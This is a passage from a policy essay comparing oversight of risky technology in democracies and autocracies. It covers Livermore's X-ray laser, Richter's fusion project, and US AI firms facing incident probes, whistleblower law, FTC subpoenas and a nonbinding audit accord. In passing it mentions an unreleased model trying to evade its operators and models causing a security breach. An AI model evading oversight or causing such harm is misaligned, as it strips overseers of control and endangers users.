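Much of this resembles what happened in the weapons programmes of autocracies. Batzel stopped written corrections from reaching the president's advisers, much as Iraq's nuclear commissioners kept Jafar's bad news from Saddam. Teller used his access to bypass a sceptical manager, as an Iraqi scientist did to win support for a drone. Teller's letters also contained qualifiers such as "in principle", which made them hard to call false.

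Woodruff suffered less for his dissent than he might have under Saddam. He lost his post and worried about losing another, but by 1988 he headed Livermore's work on checking Soviet compliance with arms treaties and was defending his views in a newspaper. More importantly, Brown could order an investigation without Reagan's permission, whereas the commission that exposed Richter's fusion reactor could visit it only because Perón agreed.

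The correction took longer in the democracy. Perón closed Richter's project 20 months after announcing its success, while the American government took more than four years after Teller's first letter to cut the laser's budget. Balseiro could refute Richter with a calculation and a radiation detector, whereas the Americans needed secret underground nuclear tests, so the type of regime does not explain all of the difference. Scientists at a rival weapons laboratory found the measurement error in the X-ray tests, and an autocrat could also use rival experts this way, as Beria did.

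Livermore remained too optimistic after the affair. The Department of Energy also funded its next giant laser, the National Ignition Facility, which looked like a civilian project. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, GAO found that officials had knowingly played down the laser's technical problems and understated its cost to win funding from Congress. Laser Focus World's *Government officials still arguing over National Ignition Facility price tag* reports that the department's revised estimate was $3.3 billion, but GAO said this left out $600 million of research. GAO again discovered the problem only after Congress had committed to the project.

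### Checks on American AI companies

The leading American AI laboratories are private companies, so they report to investors and customers as well as to the government. Stronger models earn them money and news of an accident can lead to lawsuits, so they too have reasons to play down failures.

News outlets still expose some of these failures. On September 26, 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some previously undisclosed. Many may turn out to be harmless. But Walker notes that two days later Florida's attorney general cited the report when asking a court for an injunction against OpenAI. The day after that, a public interest law group sued the company over the Hugging Face breach. The courts had not yet decided whether either complaint was justified, but the information reached them within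 days.

OpenAI has also announced bad news itself. It said its own models had caused the Hugging Face breach, and on September 28 it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of poor results in safety tests. Stopping a release costs a company money, so the halt is better evidence of concern than a speech about risk. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to the decision, which would mean outside pressure had an effect.

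California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who notices a problem during other work may not be protected. The law may also have little effect in practice. Hardman notes that California already had a whistleblower statute when Livermore sidelined Woodruff.

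The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents that a company would prefer to keep private. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026) had first reported the subpoenas for Axios, in *Scoop*. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to an Axios source quoted in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

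Investigators could therefore compare what a company told its customers with what its engineers knew at the time. But the investigation concerns possible harm to consumers, and a company that said nothing about an unreleased model trying to evade its operators might not have misled any customer. The subpoenas give the FTC real power, but it has not yet published any findings.

Private AI companies have so far only promised outside audits. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Donald Trump in September, and on December 3 they agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Semafor called the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force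 Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that companies face no penalty for missing the deadline.

The companies will hire the auditors themselves, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors are therefore due to start before they have agreed standards to apply. Walker writes that the accord's rules resemble what the companies were already doing. The audits would become a serious check if auditors could run their own tests on unreleased models and publish the results without the company's approval.

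### Companies that stress danger

Some American AI executives often speak about danger and ask for stricter rules. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, thinks they want to frighten the public into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors out. Stricter rules could have that effect. A testing rule that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales, but 40 percent at one with $50 million.

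The executives may also believe what they say, or want customers to infer that a dangerous model must be a powerful one. An executive can have several of these motives at once, and we can't tell from a speech which matters most. The company's actions would be better evidence, such as whether it supports rules that would hurt it more than its rivals, or delays a profitable model when its own tests go badly, as OpenAI did in September.

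A company can also exaggerate the danger of AI in general while hiding accidents with its own models. Similarly, Chinese scientists' public warnings seldom accuse a particular laboratory.

### What a fair comparison would need

To isolate the effect of autocracy, researchers would have to compare laboratories that work on the same technology. A laser that must be tested with nuclear explosions is harder to check than a chatbot that anyone can download, under any government. They should also match the laboratories' ownership and secrecy. Livermore was a secret state laboratory, so it is a better match for a military AI institute in China than OpenAI is. A laboratory's openness can matter more than its country's form of government. Critics in Zurich needed only days to expose K2 Think's inflated test scores because its makers in Abu Dhabi had published the model and its data.

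The laboratories being compared should also have similar stakes. A laboratory that is slightly behind has more reason to cut corners than one with a secure lead, and China's laboratories have usually been behind America's. If China's laboratories took the lead and American companies became more reckless, the race would explain more of the danger than the regime.

Concealment is the hardest problem to solve. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy each have 100 AI accidents, of which 99 are small and one is a catastrophe that nobody can hide. The democracy's press discovers 60 percent of the small accidents, while only 5 percent become known in the autocracy. The public record would then show about 60 accidents in the democracy and six in the autocracy, so the democracy would wrongly seem to have ten times as many. The autocracy would wrongly seem far worse at preventing small failures from becoming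 disasters, because one in six of its known accidents would be a catastrophe, compared with one in 60 of the democracy's.

Drexel and Kelley's examples, Chernobyl and COVID-19, were too large to hide, so they may not be typical of failures in autocracies. Counts of AI incidents could also mislead, by making American companies look worse than Chinese ones even if they were no more careless and no less honest with their government. Lawsuits and subpoenas may soon expose many more American failures, while similar Chinese records stay secret. Martinez avoided part of this problem in his study of growth figures by regime type because he could compare the figures with satellite images of lights, which are recorded the same way in every country. No comparable record of AI accidents exists.
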